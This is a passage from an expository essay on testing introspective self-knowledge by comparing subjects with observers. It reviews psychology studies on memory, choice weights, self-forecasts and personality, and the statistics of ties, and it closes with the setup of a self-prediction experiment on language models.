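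Even when people are scored separately, subjects aren't always more accurate than observers. In a study by Weiss and Brown, women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences, then reported how much each had mattered. Weiss and Brown estimated the actual weights with a regression, which finds the combination of factors that best predicts each woman's recorded moods. The women's reports were far from these weights and almost identical to observers' answers. The weights came from correlations rather than experiments, so they may not have measured causes. Wilson, Laser and Stone avoided this objection in 1982 by asking what predicted people's moods instead of what caused them, and got similar results.

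MacCoun suspects that two months was too long for people to remember what had affected them. In his own experiment, he asked for the reports sooner and gave the observers much more information. Subjects read descriptions of 32 people, who differed in gender, intelligence, attractiveness, extraversion and politics, and rated each person. Some subjects thought aloud while rating, some were told to pay careful attention to how they decided, and the rest had no special instructions. Each member of a separate group of observers was paired with one subject, read the same descriptions and learned every rating that subject gave. If the subject had thought aloud, the observer also heard the tape.

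These observers could see the pattern in the ratings as well as the subjects could, so if subjects had been more accurate, that would have been better evidence of introspection than the self-advantage in Wright and Rip's study. MacCoun scored each person by correlating the five traits' actual influence with their reported influence. The average score across subjects and observers was .35, significantly better than chance. He found no significant differences among subjects who reported at once, subjects who reported a week later, and observers, and concluded that he had failed to demonstrate introspective access.

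By 1987, White considered the original proposal untestable and the tests of a simpler version inconclusive. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) quote his verdict in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, and add that nobody was continuing the experiments systematically. They cite work by Gavanski and Hoffman and by Wilson and Stone, among others, as evidence that the possible influences on a report are hard to separate when comparing subjects with observers.

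Wilson continued to argue, mostly from other kinds of evidence, that people have limited insight into themselves. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, describe joggers who judge a hill to be steeper after a long run but can still set a tilting board to match its slope. They hold that people cannot access a large part of the mind, however much they introspect. This limit covers only part of the mind, so subjects could still do better than observers on some questions. It is also a claim about what introspection can reach, whereas the 1977 prediction was that subjects and observers would generally be equally accurate.

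Psychologists have since returned to scoring individuals. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes*, for example, estimated each person's weights from her choices. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested 727 people in two studies, using tasks that induced 11 well-known biases, such as the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone colours judgments of particular traits. After each task, participants said whether and how the bias had influenced them. Across tasks, their reports correlated between .3 and .45 with the actual influence, and many participants were almost perfectly accurate.

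Morris and colleagues conclude that people are significantly aware of their biases. But their abstract mentions no observers, and without them the correlations can't show that people predict their own biases better than observers would. If the correlations partly reflect differences between biases, anyone who knows which biases are usually strong could also score above zero. The participants with near-perfect scores are more interesting, but if each score rests on only 11 biases, some people will score very well by chance. To test whether these participants have privileged access, an experimenter would need observers to predict the same people's biases.

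### When is a difference small enough to be a tie?

MacCoun found no significant difference between subjects and observers, but the study was too small to show that they were equally accurate. About 50 people gave each kind of report, and each person's accuracy was a correlation over five traits. Chance alone gives such a correlation a standard deviation of roughly .45 across people. The 95% interval on the difference between subjects and observers would therefore have extended about .18 in each direction. A self-advantage of .10, which would be large next to an average accuracy of .35, could easily have gone undetected.

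The same problem arises with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a subject and an observer each answer 500 independent questions, and both are right about 75% of the time. The margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.054

or about 5 percentage points either way. If their scores are identical, the data are still compatible with a self-advantage of 5 points and with an observer's advantage of the same size. Someone who wants to claim a tie should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then check that the whole interval falls inside that limit. If a difference of 3 points would matter, 500 questions are too few. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,600 questions for each of them.

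Giving the subject and the observer the same questions can reduce the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy. If they answer the same 500 questions and exactly one of them is right on 50, the margin falls to about 2.8 points, because they are both right or both wrong on the other 450. If their errors are unrelated, exactly one of them will be right on about 188, and the margin stays at about 5 points.

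The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 500 answers on each side come from ten people who answer 50 questions each, and differences between people account for 5% of the variation in whether an answer is right. Each set of 500 then carries about as much information as 145 independent answers, and the margin grows to about 10 points.

Measurement error in the ground truth also makes a tie more likely. Studies that score each person are particularly at risk because they have to estimate each person's real influences from a few dozen ratings. MacCoun's subjects liked intelligent people only 0.22 points more than people of average intelligence. If a subject's ratings vary by 1.5 points for other reasons, an estimate of that effect from her 32 ratings has a standard error of about 0.53, more than twice the effect itself. Such errors lower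 both subjects' and observers' scores. If they make up half of the variation in the measured influences, a subject whose reports really correlate .80 with her influences will score about .57, and an observer whose true correlation is .50 will score about .35. The self-advantage then shrinks from .30 to .21.

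## Deciding how much the observer knows

Wright and Rip's students did better than parents who apparently hadn't seen the students' rankings, while MacCoun's subjects did no better than observers who had seen all their ratings. The two studies also differed in size and method, but what the observers knew may explain much of the contrast. Telling observers more can turn the subjects' advantage into a tie or even a loss, so neither result means much on its own.

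### What each kind of observer rules out

An experimenter can give observers only a description of the situation, as Nisbett and Bellows did in 1977. She can also tell them how people in general behaved in it, or show them what the subject did.

Observers who have only a description must rely on a causal theory. If a subject is more accurate than they are, she probably used something besides the theory they all share, but it may only have been her memory of what she did, as with Wright and Rip's students. If the observers know how people in general behaved and she is still more accurate, she probably knows something about how she differs from the average, though that could come from memory too. Observers who have seen her own behaviour have the evidence that, on Bem's account, she would use herself. If she is more accurate than they are, she either has further information or makes better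 use of the same information.

A tie between the subject and the observers is most informative when the observers know least. Even a subject who infers everything about herself should usually beat someone who has only a description, because she knows her own history and what she has just done. If she can't, her report probably contains little beyond common knowledge. A tie with observers who have seen all her behaviour is less surprising. Bem would predict it, but it can also happen if she introspects and the observers infer the same thing. An advantage over these observers is harder to explain by inference alone.

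The strength of the evidence depends on how much the observer knows, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a subject who only infers would beat poorly informed observers 80% of the time, and one who introspects would beat them 95% of the time. Beating them is then very weak evidence for introspection (95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1), while failing to beat them favours inference by 20 to 5, or 4 to 1. Against well-informed observers, the two figures might be 10% and 50%. Beating them would then favour introspection by 5 to 1, and failing to beat them would favour inference by only 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1.

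These odds hold only if well-informed observers use what they have seen. The more they overlook, the more a subject's advantage over them resembles an advantage over observers who saw nothing.

### The average person as observer

Memory research has good ground truth for this kind of comparison. Someone who can't recall the capital of Delaware may still feel that she would recognise it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing, and they can check it later with a multiple-choice question.

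Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, asked 168 undergraduates general-knowledge questions until each had missed at least a dozen. The students then compared the missed questions two or three at a time, saying which answer they would be more likely to recognise, and the researchers used these choices to rank the questions. Most students then took a multiple-choice test on the questions. The others relearned the answers or tried to read them as they flashed briefly on a screen.

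In place of observers, the researchers used two rankings based on other people. One ranked the questions by how many people in an earlier sample had recalled the answer. The other ranked them by how confident people had been that they would recognise an answer they couldn't recall. The researchers correlated all three rankings with each student's later performance, using a measure called gamma. If a student does better on one of two questions, a ranking with a gamma of G puts that question higher with probability (1 + G) ÷ 2.

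| Ranking | Mean correlation with the student's performance | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| How many other people recalled the answer | .38 | 69% |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | .28 | 64% |
| Other people's average feeling of knowing | .12 | 56% |

The students therefore had a self-advantage of .16 over other people's average feelings and −.10 over other people's actual performance. Both differences were statistically significant overall, although other people's performance predicted significantly better only on the multiple-choice tests. The students' feelings also correlated .41 with other people's average feelings, which was higher than their correlation with the students' own performance.

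Even when other people's average results predict a student's performance better than she does, she may still know something that the average leaves out. Nelson and colleagues looked at pairs of questions that other people had found about equally hard. On these pairs, the students' own rankings correlated .34 with what they later recognised, while the ranking by difficulty correlated only .08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The students evidently had some privileged access. For instance, a student may know that she took a geography course and use this to predict that she will recognise a state capital.

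The researchers couldn't explain why students with this extra information still did worse overall. They ruled out random inconsistency as the main cause, because students who repeated some of the comparisons gave the same answer 83% of the time and changed their minds mostly about questions they had ranked close together. They suggested that people may pay too little attention to how hard a question is for everyone.

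The choice of questions also affects the result. When the researchers kept only the questions each student had ranked highest and lowest, the students' correlation was .77 and the difficulty ranking's was .69, a difference that could be due to chance. When they kept only the questions other people had found easiest and hardest, the students' correlation was .50 and the difficulty ranking's was .87. Picking questions from the top and bottom of one ranking favours that ranking, so an experimenter should choose them without looking at either ranking.

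A table of other people's results is also a much more accurate guide to how hard a question is than a human observer's guess about the average person. Nelson and colleagues cite a study in which undergraduates estimated how many people could answer questions that they had failed to answer themselves. The line fitted to their estimates gives a guess of 31% for a question that 10% of people could answer, and 51% for one that 90% could answer. The table is the better comparison for testing whether outside evidence is enough to predict the subject, while human guesses are better for testing whether the subject could have reached her answer by thinking about people in general.

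Nelson and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of privileged access. A person may know things that others happen not to know, such as which of two friends burned his hand, or things that others could never know, such as how pain feels to her. Nelson and colleagues use the first meaning. Someone who had been there could have seen who burned his hand, so this kind of privileged access shrinks as the observer sees more.

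### An observer who watched the attempt

Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993), in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, varied how much human observers knew about each subject. The 106 subjects tried to answer general-information questions, predicted which unanswered ones they would be most likely to get right on a multiple-choice test, and then took the test. One observer watched each subject try to recall the answers and predicted which unanswered questions that subject would be most likely to get right. Another observer made these predictions with virtually no information about the subject.

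The subjects were the most accurate, followed by the observers who had watched them and then the judges. The observers' advantage over the judges shows that people can learn something about another person's memory by watching her search it. Both the observers' and the subjects' predictions were related to whether the subject gave a wrong answer or none at all, how long she took before giving up, and how plausible her wrong answers were.

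If Jameson and colleagues had used only the judges, they would have found a larger self-advantage, but part of it would have come from cues that anyone in the room could have noticed. Comparing the subjects with the observers removes that part, to the extent that the observers noticed the cues. The remaining advantage suggests that the subjects also had information that their behaviour didn't reveal.

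This information may not have been read directly from memory. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argues that a feeling of knowing depends on the partial information that comes to mind during the search. Someone who can't name the capital of Chile may remember that it begins with S, or that she once saw a photograph of it, and conclude that she would know the name if she saw it. She has privileged access to these fragments because an observer can't see them. But she uses them to infer that she will recognise the answer, and has no direct access to whether it is stored.

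The comparison also left out data on how hard each question was for other people, the kind of information that had predicted results better than the students did in 1986. An observer who had this data and had also watched the subject might have done better than the subject. The 1993 result shows that people know more about their own memories than others pick up by watching, but not that they know more than an outsider could find out.

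People also predicted their own memory better than other people's in the three experiments of *Predicting others' memory performance*, where they judged how well various cues would help someone remember a word. Their judgments about others were still more accurate than chance.

### Observers who saw a hundred choices

In *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* (2025), Adam Morris, Ryan Carlson, Hedy Kober and M. J. Crockett returned to the 1970s question of whether people know what influenced their judgments. They report five studies with 1,144 Americans, recruited online to match the national population in age, race and gender. Of these, 723 made choices and 421 were observers. Researchers have since given a version of the task to language models.

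Each decider made 100 choices, each between two options. The options were homes to rent in two of the studies and real films in a third. A table described each option on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes, or plot and dialogue for the films. The deciders had to wait seven seconds before choosing. In the film study, each decider later had to watch the trailer of a film she had chosen, so the choices had a small consequence. The researchers told the deciders to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it.

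To get the ground truth, the researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices. The standard model gives each option a value by multiplying its score on each attribute by the weight the person gives that attribute, and adding up the results:

value = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + … + weight₉ × score₉

The probability of choosing A over B then depends on the difference in value:

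probability of A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (value of A − value of B)))

Here k measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen a weight of 0.20 and everything else zero. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 and 0.8. Their values are 0.715 and 0.46, and if k is 4, she will choose A about 73% of the time. The fitting works backwards from her 100 choices to find the weights that best account for them.

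People often simplify such choices, so the researchers also fitted models with three shortcuts. A person might consider only one attribute, weight all the attributes she considers equally, or note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. These shortcuts can combine, which gives six possible methods, including the standard model. The standard model fitted best for only about 40% of deciders. The researchers argue that earlier studies probably misjudged people's awareness by assuming that everyone used it. In tests on simulated choices, the procedure identified the right shortcuts for at least 80% of simulated deciders and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

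After the 100 choices, the deciders rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each shortcut. The researchers correlated each person's nine reported weights with their nine fitted weights, then averaged the correlations across people. The average was .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films.

About half of the deciders in the home studies had an easy task, because they used a single attribute and could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Even without the people who used a single attribute, the average correlations were .75 and .82 for homes and .52 for films. The deciders were worse at reporting their method. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

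The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of .44 between the reported and fitted weights. Only three predicted .80, and none predicted more. They also predicted that 36% of the deciders would get their own method fully correct, which was almost exactly right.

High accuracy could still have come from inference, so Studies 3A and 3B added observers. The researchers matched each observer with a decider from the first home study or the film study. The observer saw the same pairs of options, learned after seven seconds which option the decider had chosen, and had to click on it. After all 100 choices, the observer answered the same questions about the decider's weights and shortcuts.

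| | Homes (Study 3A) | Films (Study 3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deciders | 237 | 235 |
| Number of observers | 212 | 209 |
| Deciders' mean correlation with the fitted weights | .80 | .57 |
| Observers' mean correlation with the fitted weights | .63 | .32 |
| Self-advantage | .17 | .25 |

Subtracting the published differences from the deciders' means gives the observers' means. These are consistent with the paper's statement that the deciders' correlations were 27% to 78% higher than the observers'. Rescaling the published intervals gives rough 95% ranges for the self-advantage of .11 to .23 on homes and .19 to .31 on films, so either advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

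The self-advantage was less clear for the choice method. Deciders were 24% to 35% more likely than observers to report the fully correct combination of shortcuts, but most tests of method accuracy were barely significant. One test in the film study was not significant, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

The observers' correlation for a stranger's weights on homes was .63, higher than the .44 that the decision scientists had expected people to achieve for their own weights. A reader who saw only the deciders' correlation of .80 might have taken all of it as evidence of introspection, although people could reach much of that accuracy by watching someone else decide.

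### What the observers may have missed

An advantage over observers who saw every choice is stronger evidence of privileged self-knowledge, if the observers made good use of what they saw. These observers could certainly have learned more from the choices. The researchers calculated the fitted weights from the choices alone, so an observer who ran the same calculation would have scored a perfect 1, far better than the deciders. The deciders' advantage therefore shows that they arrived at these weights more accurately than a person does by watching 100 choices and trying to sum them up, but it can't show that they had information about the weights that was missing from their behaviour.

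This is still a problem for Bem's account, because a decider who learned her weights by looking back over her choices would presumably find those choices as hard to sum up as an observer does. Human observers are thus a reasonable stand-in for a subject who infers things about herself, but they don't show everything an outsider could discover. An experimenter would need something like the fitted model for that.

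Human observers may also have done worse than the deciders because they were less interested in the task, which has nothing to do with introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying observers, but not deciders, a bonus for accuracy and by excluding observers who clicked on the decider's option less than 95% of the time. But an observer can click on the right button without reading the table, while a decider has to compare the two homes to choose between them. The bonus makes observers less likely to skip the table, and paying some of them a much larger one would show whether lack of effort was still lowering their accuracy.

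Observers who try hard can still miss what behaviour means if they have not done the task themselves. In *Metacognition and mindreading* (2010), people who had studied some material tended to predict that they would best remember the items they had spent the least time on. People predicting another learner's memory used study time in this way only if they had already done the task themselves. The observers in Studies 3A and 3B had made no choices of their own, so they may have missed signs that a decider would have understood from experience. An experimenter could check this by having half of the observers do the choice task first.

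Observers who do the task first may be more likely to assume that the decider shares their preferences. A man who cares about kitchens, for example, may notice every choice that fits a love of kitchens and overlook those that don't. Morris, Carlson and colleagues offer indirect evidence against this. They found that observers who were demographically similar to their decider were no more accurate, and that similarity explained only about 1% of the differences in observers' accuracy. If observers were projecting their own preferences, and similar people wanted similar homes, the similar observers should have been more accurate.

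The researchers ran this check mainly to test a different objection, that deciders succeed because they have theories about people like themselves. A New Yorker might know that people like her will accept a small flat in a good location, while an observer from elsewhere might not know this. The check does little to rule out either objection if age, race and gender have little to do with what people want in a home. A more direct test of projection would be to measure the observers' own weights and see whether their estimates of the decider's weights err towards their own.

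Removing projection might not help observers much. Tullis and Feder (2022) found that when people estimated what novices would know, making them rely less on their own knowledge did not make their estimates more accurate. They concluded that the estimators mainly lacked good cues to what others knew. The observers in the choice studies had 100 choices to go on, though, so projection could have reduced their accuracy more by distracting them from better evidence.

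The people making the choices may also have used private facts, such as memories of turning down small flats. Morris, Carlson and colleagues reply that people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate about themselves. They add that choosing from a table of nine attributes isn't much like choosing a real home. They accept that none of this rules out such explanations. They suggest changing how people choose in some way that is hard to predict, then checking whether their reports change to match.

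### Reports that follow a change in preferences

Carlson and colleagues tried something similar with generosity and other motives in *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*. In five experiments with 2,191 people, they compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences implied by their choices. The reports correlated strongly with these preferences. In one experiment, a separate group of observers judged the subjects' motives less accurately than the subjects did.

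In two further experiments, the researchers shifted people's social preferences and measured how accurately people reported them before and after. The reports changed to match the new preferences. This is hard to explain if people repeat a fixed belief about themselves, such as "I am a generous person", because that belief would be out of date after the shift.

A subject could still have updated her report by inference, either by noticing that she was now giving away more money or by guessing how the intervention would affect someone like her. To rule out both, an experimenter could show observers the intervention and the subject's choices before and after it, then ask them how her preferences had changed. Carlson and colleagues compared subjects with observers in a different experiment, so the updating is evidence against a fixed belief but doesn't establish a self-advantage.

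They also found that people whose motives differed from their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. Observers have less reason to protect the subject's self-image, so the self-advantage should be smaller for generosity than for motives people don't mind admitting.

A correlation may also fail to detect such a bias. Suppose three people's real concern for others is 10, 20 and 30 on some scale, and they report 30, 40 and 50. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every report is 20 points too high. An observer who rates them 15, 15 and 35 has a correlation of only .87 but is off by just 5 points each time. The subjects therefore have a self-advantage of .13 by correlation, even though their average error is four times the observer's.

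## People's forecasts of their own conduct against forecasts by others

The closest human equivalent of self-prediction in a language model is a person's forecast of her own conduct. Other people have often predicted more accurately than the person herself whether she would do something admirable, even though she knows her own plans.

### Overestimating one's own good deeds

People commonly think they are more generous than their peers. The average person can't be more generous than average, so people must be overrating themselves, underrating others, or both. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, tested which. In one study, students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity drive and estimated how many of their peers would. In other studies, students made the same kinds of predictions about voting in a presidential election or cooperating in a prisoner's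 dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives these results:

| | Forecast for self | Forecast for peers | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting | 90% | 67% | 61% |

The students' forecasts for themselves were 23 to 40 percentage points too high, while their forecasts for peers were 3 to 13 points too high, so most of the error came from the students overrating themselves.

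Students also misjudged how much their circumstances would affect them. Emily Balcetis and Dunning asked students to predict what would happen if a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. The students said they would be about 90% likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They thought that 72% of other students would help when alone and 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident with different students, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group. The students had overestimated how many others would help, but they expected being in a group to lower that share by 22 points, close to the actual 27, while expecting it to have no effect on themselves.

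Latané and Darley's observers denied that bystanders would influence themselves or anyone else. Balcetis and Dunning's students thought bystanders would influence other people but not themselves, perhaps because comparing both versions of the accident drew their attention to the group. Observers who answer about themselves, as most did in 1977, may therefore repeat the subjects' mistakes because they flatter themselves in the same way.

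### Two ways to be accurate

These percentages measure bias, the difference between the average forecast and the average outcome, but not discrimination. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate the people who will act from those who won't, or the occasions when someone will act from those when she won't. A student who forecasts that 56% of her peers will buy a daffodil doesn't identify which ones will. In the jigsaw study, the students who made forecasts never faced the accident, so nobody could check whether those who said they would help were the most likely to help.

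Subjects' forecasts of their own behaviour can be more biased than an observer's but discriminate better between people who will do something and people who won't. Suppose 40 of 100 students will buy a daffodil. Each student forecasts her own behaviour, and an observer makes a separate forecast for each student.

| | Students about themselves | Observer about the students |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast to buy | 80, of whom 40 buy | 40, of whom 22 buy |
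| Forecast not to buy | 20, of whom none buy | 60, of whom 18 buy |
| Bias | +40 points | 0 |
| Correct forecasts | 60% | 64% |
| Correlation between forecasts and purchases | .41 | .25 |

The students' forecasts were correct less often than the observer's, a self-advantage of −4 percentage points. But none of the students who said they wouldn't buy a daffodil bought one, while 30% of the people the observer said wouldn't buy one did. So the students knew something useful about whether they would buy, which the overall score doesn't show.

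The cancellation is easy to see if a purchase, or a forecast of one, counts as 1 and anything else as 0. The proportion of wrong forecasts then equals the average squared error, which has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance of the errors

The students' mean squared error is 0.40² + 0.24 = 0.40, and the observer's is 0 + 0.36 = 0.36. The students' errors vary less, but their self-flattery adds 0.16, which makes their total larger than the observer's.

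An experimenter can recover the hidden information by correcting the bias. Half of the students who say yes buy a daffodil and none of those who say no do, so she can replace "yes" with a 50% chance and "no" with 0%. The same correction turns the observer's forecasts into 55% and 30%. The average squared error is then 0.20 for the students and 0.225 for the observer, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 40% for everybody. She should fit the corrections on one group and test them on another, because a correction fitted to a small sample will partly reflect chance.

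Correlations are also somewhat biased when people can answer only yes or no. If 90% of students say they will vote and 61% do, the correlation can't exceed about .42, even if everyone who voted had predicted it. Asking for a probability is better because, even when everyone is too optimistic, some people can still report more confidence than others.

Epley and Dunning's second paper on the subject, *The mixed blessings of self-knowledge in behavioral prediction* (2006), has the subtitle *Enhanced Discrimination but Exacerbated Bias*, which describes the pattern in the invented example. Dunning's later summary is less favourable to self-forecasts. He writes that peers do at least as well overall on correlations too, and cites a voting study in which people's forecasts correlated .51 with their own behaviour and peers' forecasts correlated .48.

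That near-tie is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because the peers weren't outsiders in the sense that a test of privileged access requires. They made their forecasts from five pieces of information about the person's view of the election. In the study with the 90% figure, this kind of information included how interested the student was and how pleased she would be if her candidate won, which are facts that come from her own report of her feelings. The result suggests that a stranger can use a few of the subject's private facts about as well as she can, but it doesn't show that he could forecast as well without them.

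### When private knowledge makes a forecast worse

Dunning thinks people see others as constrained by circumstances and themselves as free to do what they intend. Students forecasting their own exam results rely too heavily on the mark they are aiming for, but when they forecast someone else's, they rely more on that person's past marks, which are a better guide. *On the psychology of self-prediction* describes how people often forecast by imagining an idealised version of the event, which leaves out most of the ways things could go differently.

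A student has privileged access to the mark she is aiming for. She may know it perfectly and still forecast her result badly, because intentions predict behaviour less well than she assumes. An observer who doesn't know her target can't give it too much weight. So if a subject forecasts no better than an observer, that is poor evidence that she lacks access to her present intentions.

The size of the bias also varies between groups. Dunning reports a study of children at a summer school on Mallorca, who forecast how many sweets they and others would donate if asked. A week later, children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had forecast, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had forecast. Both groups accurately forecast what their peers would give. The Spanish children may have less need to think of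 themselves as unusually generous, and it seems unlikely that they have better introspective access than the British children.

In two studies, MacDonald and Ross (1999), *Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions about Dating Relationships*, followed students' relationships and asked the students, their roommates and their parents to judge the quality of each relationship and forecast how long it would last. The students focused on the strengths of their relationships and were the most optimistic. They were also the most confident, but their forecasts tended to be less accurate than those of both groups of observers. The roommates' forecasts were the most accurate, according to a Newswise (1997) report on an earlier conference presentation of the research.

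A student presumably knows more than her parents about how she and her boyfriend get on, but her forecast of whether the relationship will last may not reflect what she knows. To test this, an experimenter can ignore the forecasts and see whose ratings of the relationship best predict whether it survives. If the student's ratings do, she has useful information, but her optimism is making her forecast less accurate.

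### Four days with a recorder

People have reason to flatter themselves about good deeds and love affairs. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, tested more ordinary behaviour, such as watching television and talking on the phone. They first asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how well people could predict 25 such behaviours in themselves and in others they knew well. The residents expected people to predict their own behaviour more accurately in every case except laughing, where they saw no real difference.

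Earlier research had given conflicting answers, partly because of its choice of ground truth. In one laboratory study, ratings by people who knew the subjects correlated .44 with the subjects' behaviour, compared with .28 for the subjects' own ratings. In another study, subjects forecast everyday events, such as forgetting an appointment, more accurately than people close to them did, but the ground truth was the subjects' own reports six months later. This method favours the subject, because someone who wrongly thinks of herself as forgetful may forecast many missed appointments and later remember too many.

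Vazire and Mehl avoided this by recording what people did. Eighty students rated how much they did various things compared with the average person, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each nominated three people who knew them well, mostly friends and parents, who rated them on the same scale. The students then wore a small recorder for four days. It switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and they couldn't tell when. This produced about 300 usable recordings per student, or two and a half hours of sound, from which assistants coded 20 behaviours. The researchers then correlated the ratings with the recorded behaviour. Some of the results were:

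| | Student's own rating | Acquaintances' combined rating |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | .55 | .39 |
| Listening to music | .40 | .34 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 |
| Spending time with others | .14 | .36 |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 |
| Average of all 20 behaviours | .26 | .26 |

The tie doesn't depend much on combining several acquaintances' opinions, since ratings by a single friend correlated .23 on average. The acquaintances also did surprisingly well, given that many were parents or hometown friends who weren't around during the four days. The students had the further advantage of being able to make their ratings come true by acting on them.

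The differences on particular behaviours are much less certain. Only three were statistically significant. The students predicted arguing more accurately, while the acquaintances were more accurate on attending class and talking one-on-one. Twenty independent tests would produce three or more such results by chance about 8% of the time. The result for arguing is especially weak because arguing occurred in only 0.2% of the recordings, less than one recording per student, so the students' apparent advantage may rest on a few arguments.

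These correlations measure only discrimination, but the average ratings suggest some bias. Both students and acquaintances rated the students as laughing much more than the average person and crying and arguing slightly less, and the acquaintances' ratings were about as flattering as the students' own. So observers who are fond of the subject may not show the low bias of Dunning's peer forecasts.

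### What it means when both ratings help

The students and their acquaintances were equally accurate, but each group knew some things that the other didn't. Adding the acquaintances' ratings to the students' own significantly improved the prediction for seven of the 20 behaviours, and so did adding the students' ratings to the acquaintances'. Each addition explained a further 4% of the variation in behaviour on average.

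If two ratings each correlate r with behaviour and correlate s with each other, the best combination of them has a correlation of

R = √(2r² ÷ (1 + s))

In Vazire and Mehl's study, self-ratings and ratings by others each had an average correlation of .26 with behavior, and .38 with each other. Combining two such ratings should give a correlation with behavior of about .31, close to the average of .33 that Vazire and Mehl found. If the two ratings had been identical, combining them would have predicted behavior no better than either alone.

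Vazire and Mehl take this as evidence that subjects and acquaintances each have unique insight. But some of the gain from combining their ratings could come from averaging out careless errors. If one friend misread the scale and another was in a hurry, their combined ratings would predict better than either friend's alone, even if both had seen the same things. An experimenter could allow for this by checking whether adding the subject's rating to one friend's improves the prediction more than adding a second friend's rating does.

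Even if the subject has different information, it may not come from introspection. A student knows how much television she watches alone in her room because she was there. Her friends could have learned the same thing from a camera in the room. She has privileged access, but she may be inferring what she is typically like from what she remembers doing. Her friends have different evidence, such as how much she talks compared with other people they know. The regression can show that the two sources of information differ, but not what either source is.

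### Traits that the subject or others judge better

In *Who Knows What About a Person* (2010), Simine Vazire proposed a model in which people judge themselves more accurately than others judge them on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. The model predicts that others will be more accurate on traits that are highly desirable or undesirable, where the subject has more at stake.

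In her own account of her results, published by the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that close acquaintances often rated people's intelligence and looks more favourably than the people did themselves. But the acquaintances gave the highest ratings to those who really were more intelligent or better looking. The self-ratings were less flattering and had almost no relationship to reality, because some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. The observers were therefore more biased but also better at telling people apart, which is the reverse of the invented daffodil example.

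Later work gives some support to the general approach, but less to its details. In *An Other Perspective on Personality*, Connelly and Ones (2010) reported three meta-analyses of ratings by family, friends and strangers, and argued that psychologists should use such ratings far more because they help explain and predict behaviour. In *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, Beer and Vazire (2017) tested the model by recording 87 people over two days and comparing ratings by the subjects, their acquaintances and strangers. The effects were modest, and Beer and Vazire call the test preliminary.

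The model is hardest to test where it predicts that the subject will be more accurate than observers, because feelings such as anxiety are hard to measure without relying on the subject's own reports. Vazire and Mehl suggest that inner traits also show up in behaviour, as cheerfulness does in laughter. But counting laughs may favour the subject's friends, who have heard her laugh and may know little about how she feels when she is quiet.

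## The test on language models

When Vazire and Mehl compared students with their friends, each side relied on its own memories, and nobody knew exactly what those were. With language models, an experimenter can choose what the subject and the observer learn about the subject's behaviour, and give both the same amount of information. She can also ask for a prediction in one session and check the behaviour in another, where the model doesn't remember its earlier answer as Wright and Rip's students could remember how they had ranked the colleges.

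Binder and colleagues used both advantages. Their subjects and observers were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (hereafter Llama). All date from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracies below describe models of that time.

### The procedure

To test whether Llama predicts itself better than GPT-4o does, the experimenters took these steps:

1. They gave Llama many short prompts at a temperature of 0 and recorded its answers. For example, a model asked which country comes next after Laos, Peru and Fiji might answer "Togo".
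2. They turned each answer into a question about one of its properties. The new question repeats the prompt, asks the model to suppose that it had received it, and asks for the second character of its response. The correct answer here is "o".
3. They finetuned Llama on about 30,000 of these questions with their answers. This produced the self-trained model, which is the subject of the test.
4. They collected the self-trained model's answers to the original prompts, because the finetuning had slightly changed its behaviour, and made a new set of questions from them.
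5. They finetuned GPT-4o on this new set, which had the same size and mix of questions as the first. This produced the cross-trained model, which is the observer.
6. They asked both models about the subject's behaviour on kinds of prompt that neither had met in training.

Step 4 slightly favours the observer, because the observer learns from the behaviour that the test will measure, while the subject learned from how it behaved before finetuning.

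The training prompts came from six datasets. They asked for the end of a Wikipedia sentence, the next country or colour in a list, the answer to a multiple-choice science question, or a choice in a dilemma about money or power. The six test datasets were similar, but used sentences from stories, lists of animals and of English words, exam questions on many subjects, and dilemmas about short-term gain and self-preservation. A model that had only memorised facts about its answers on countries would get little help from those facts when asked about animals.

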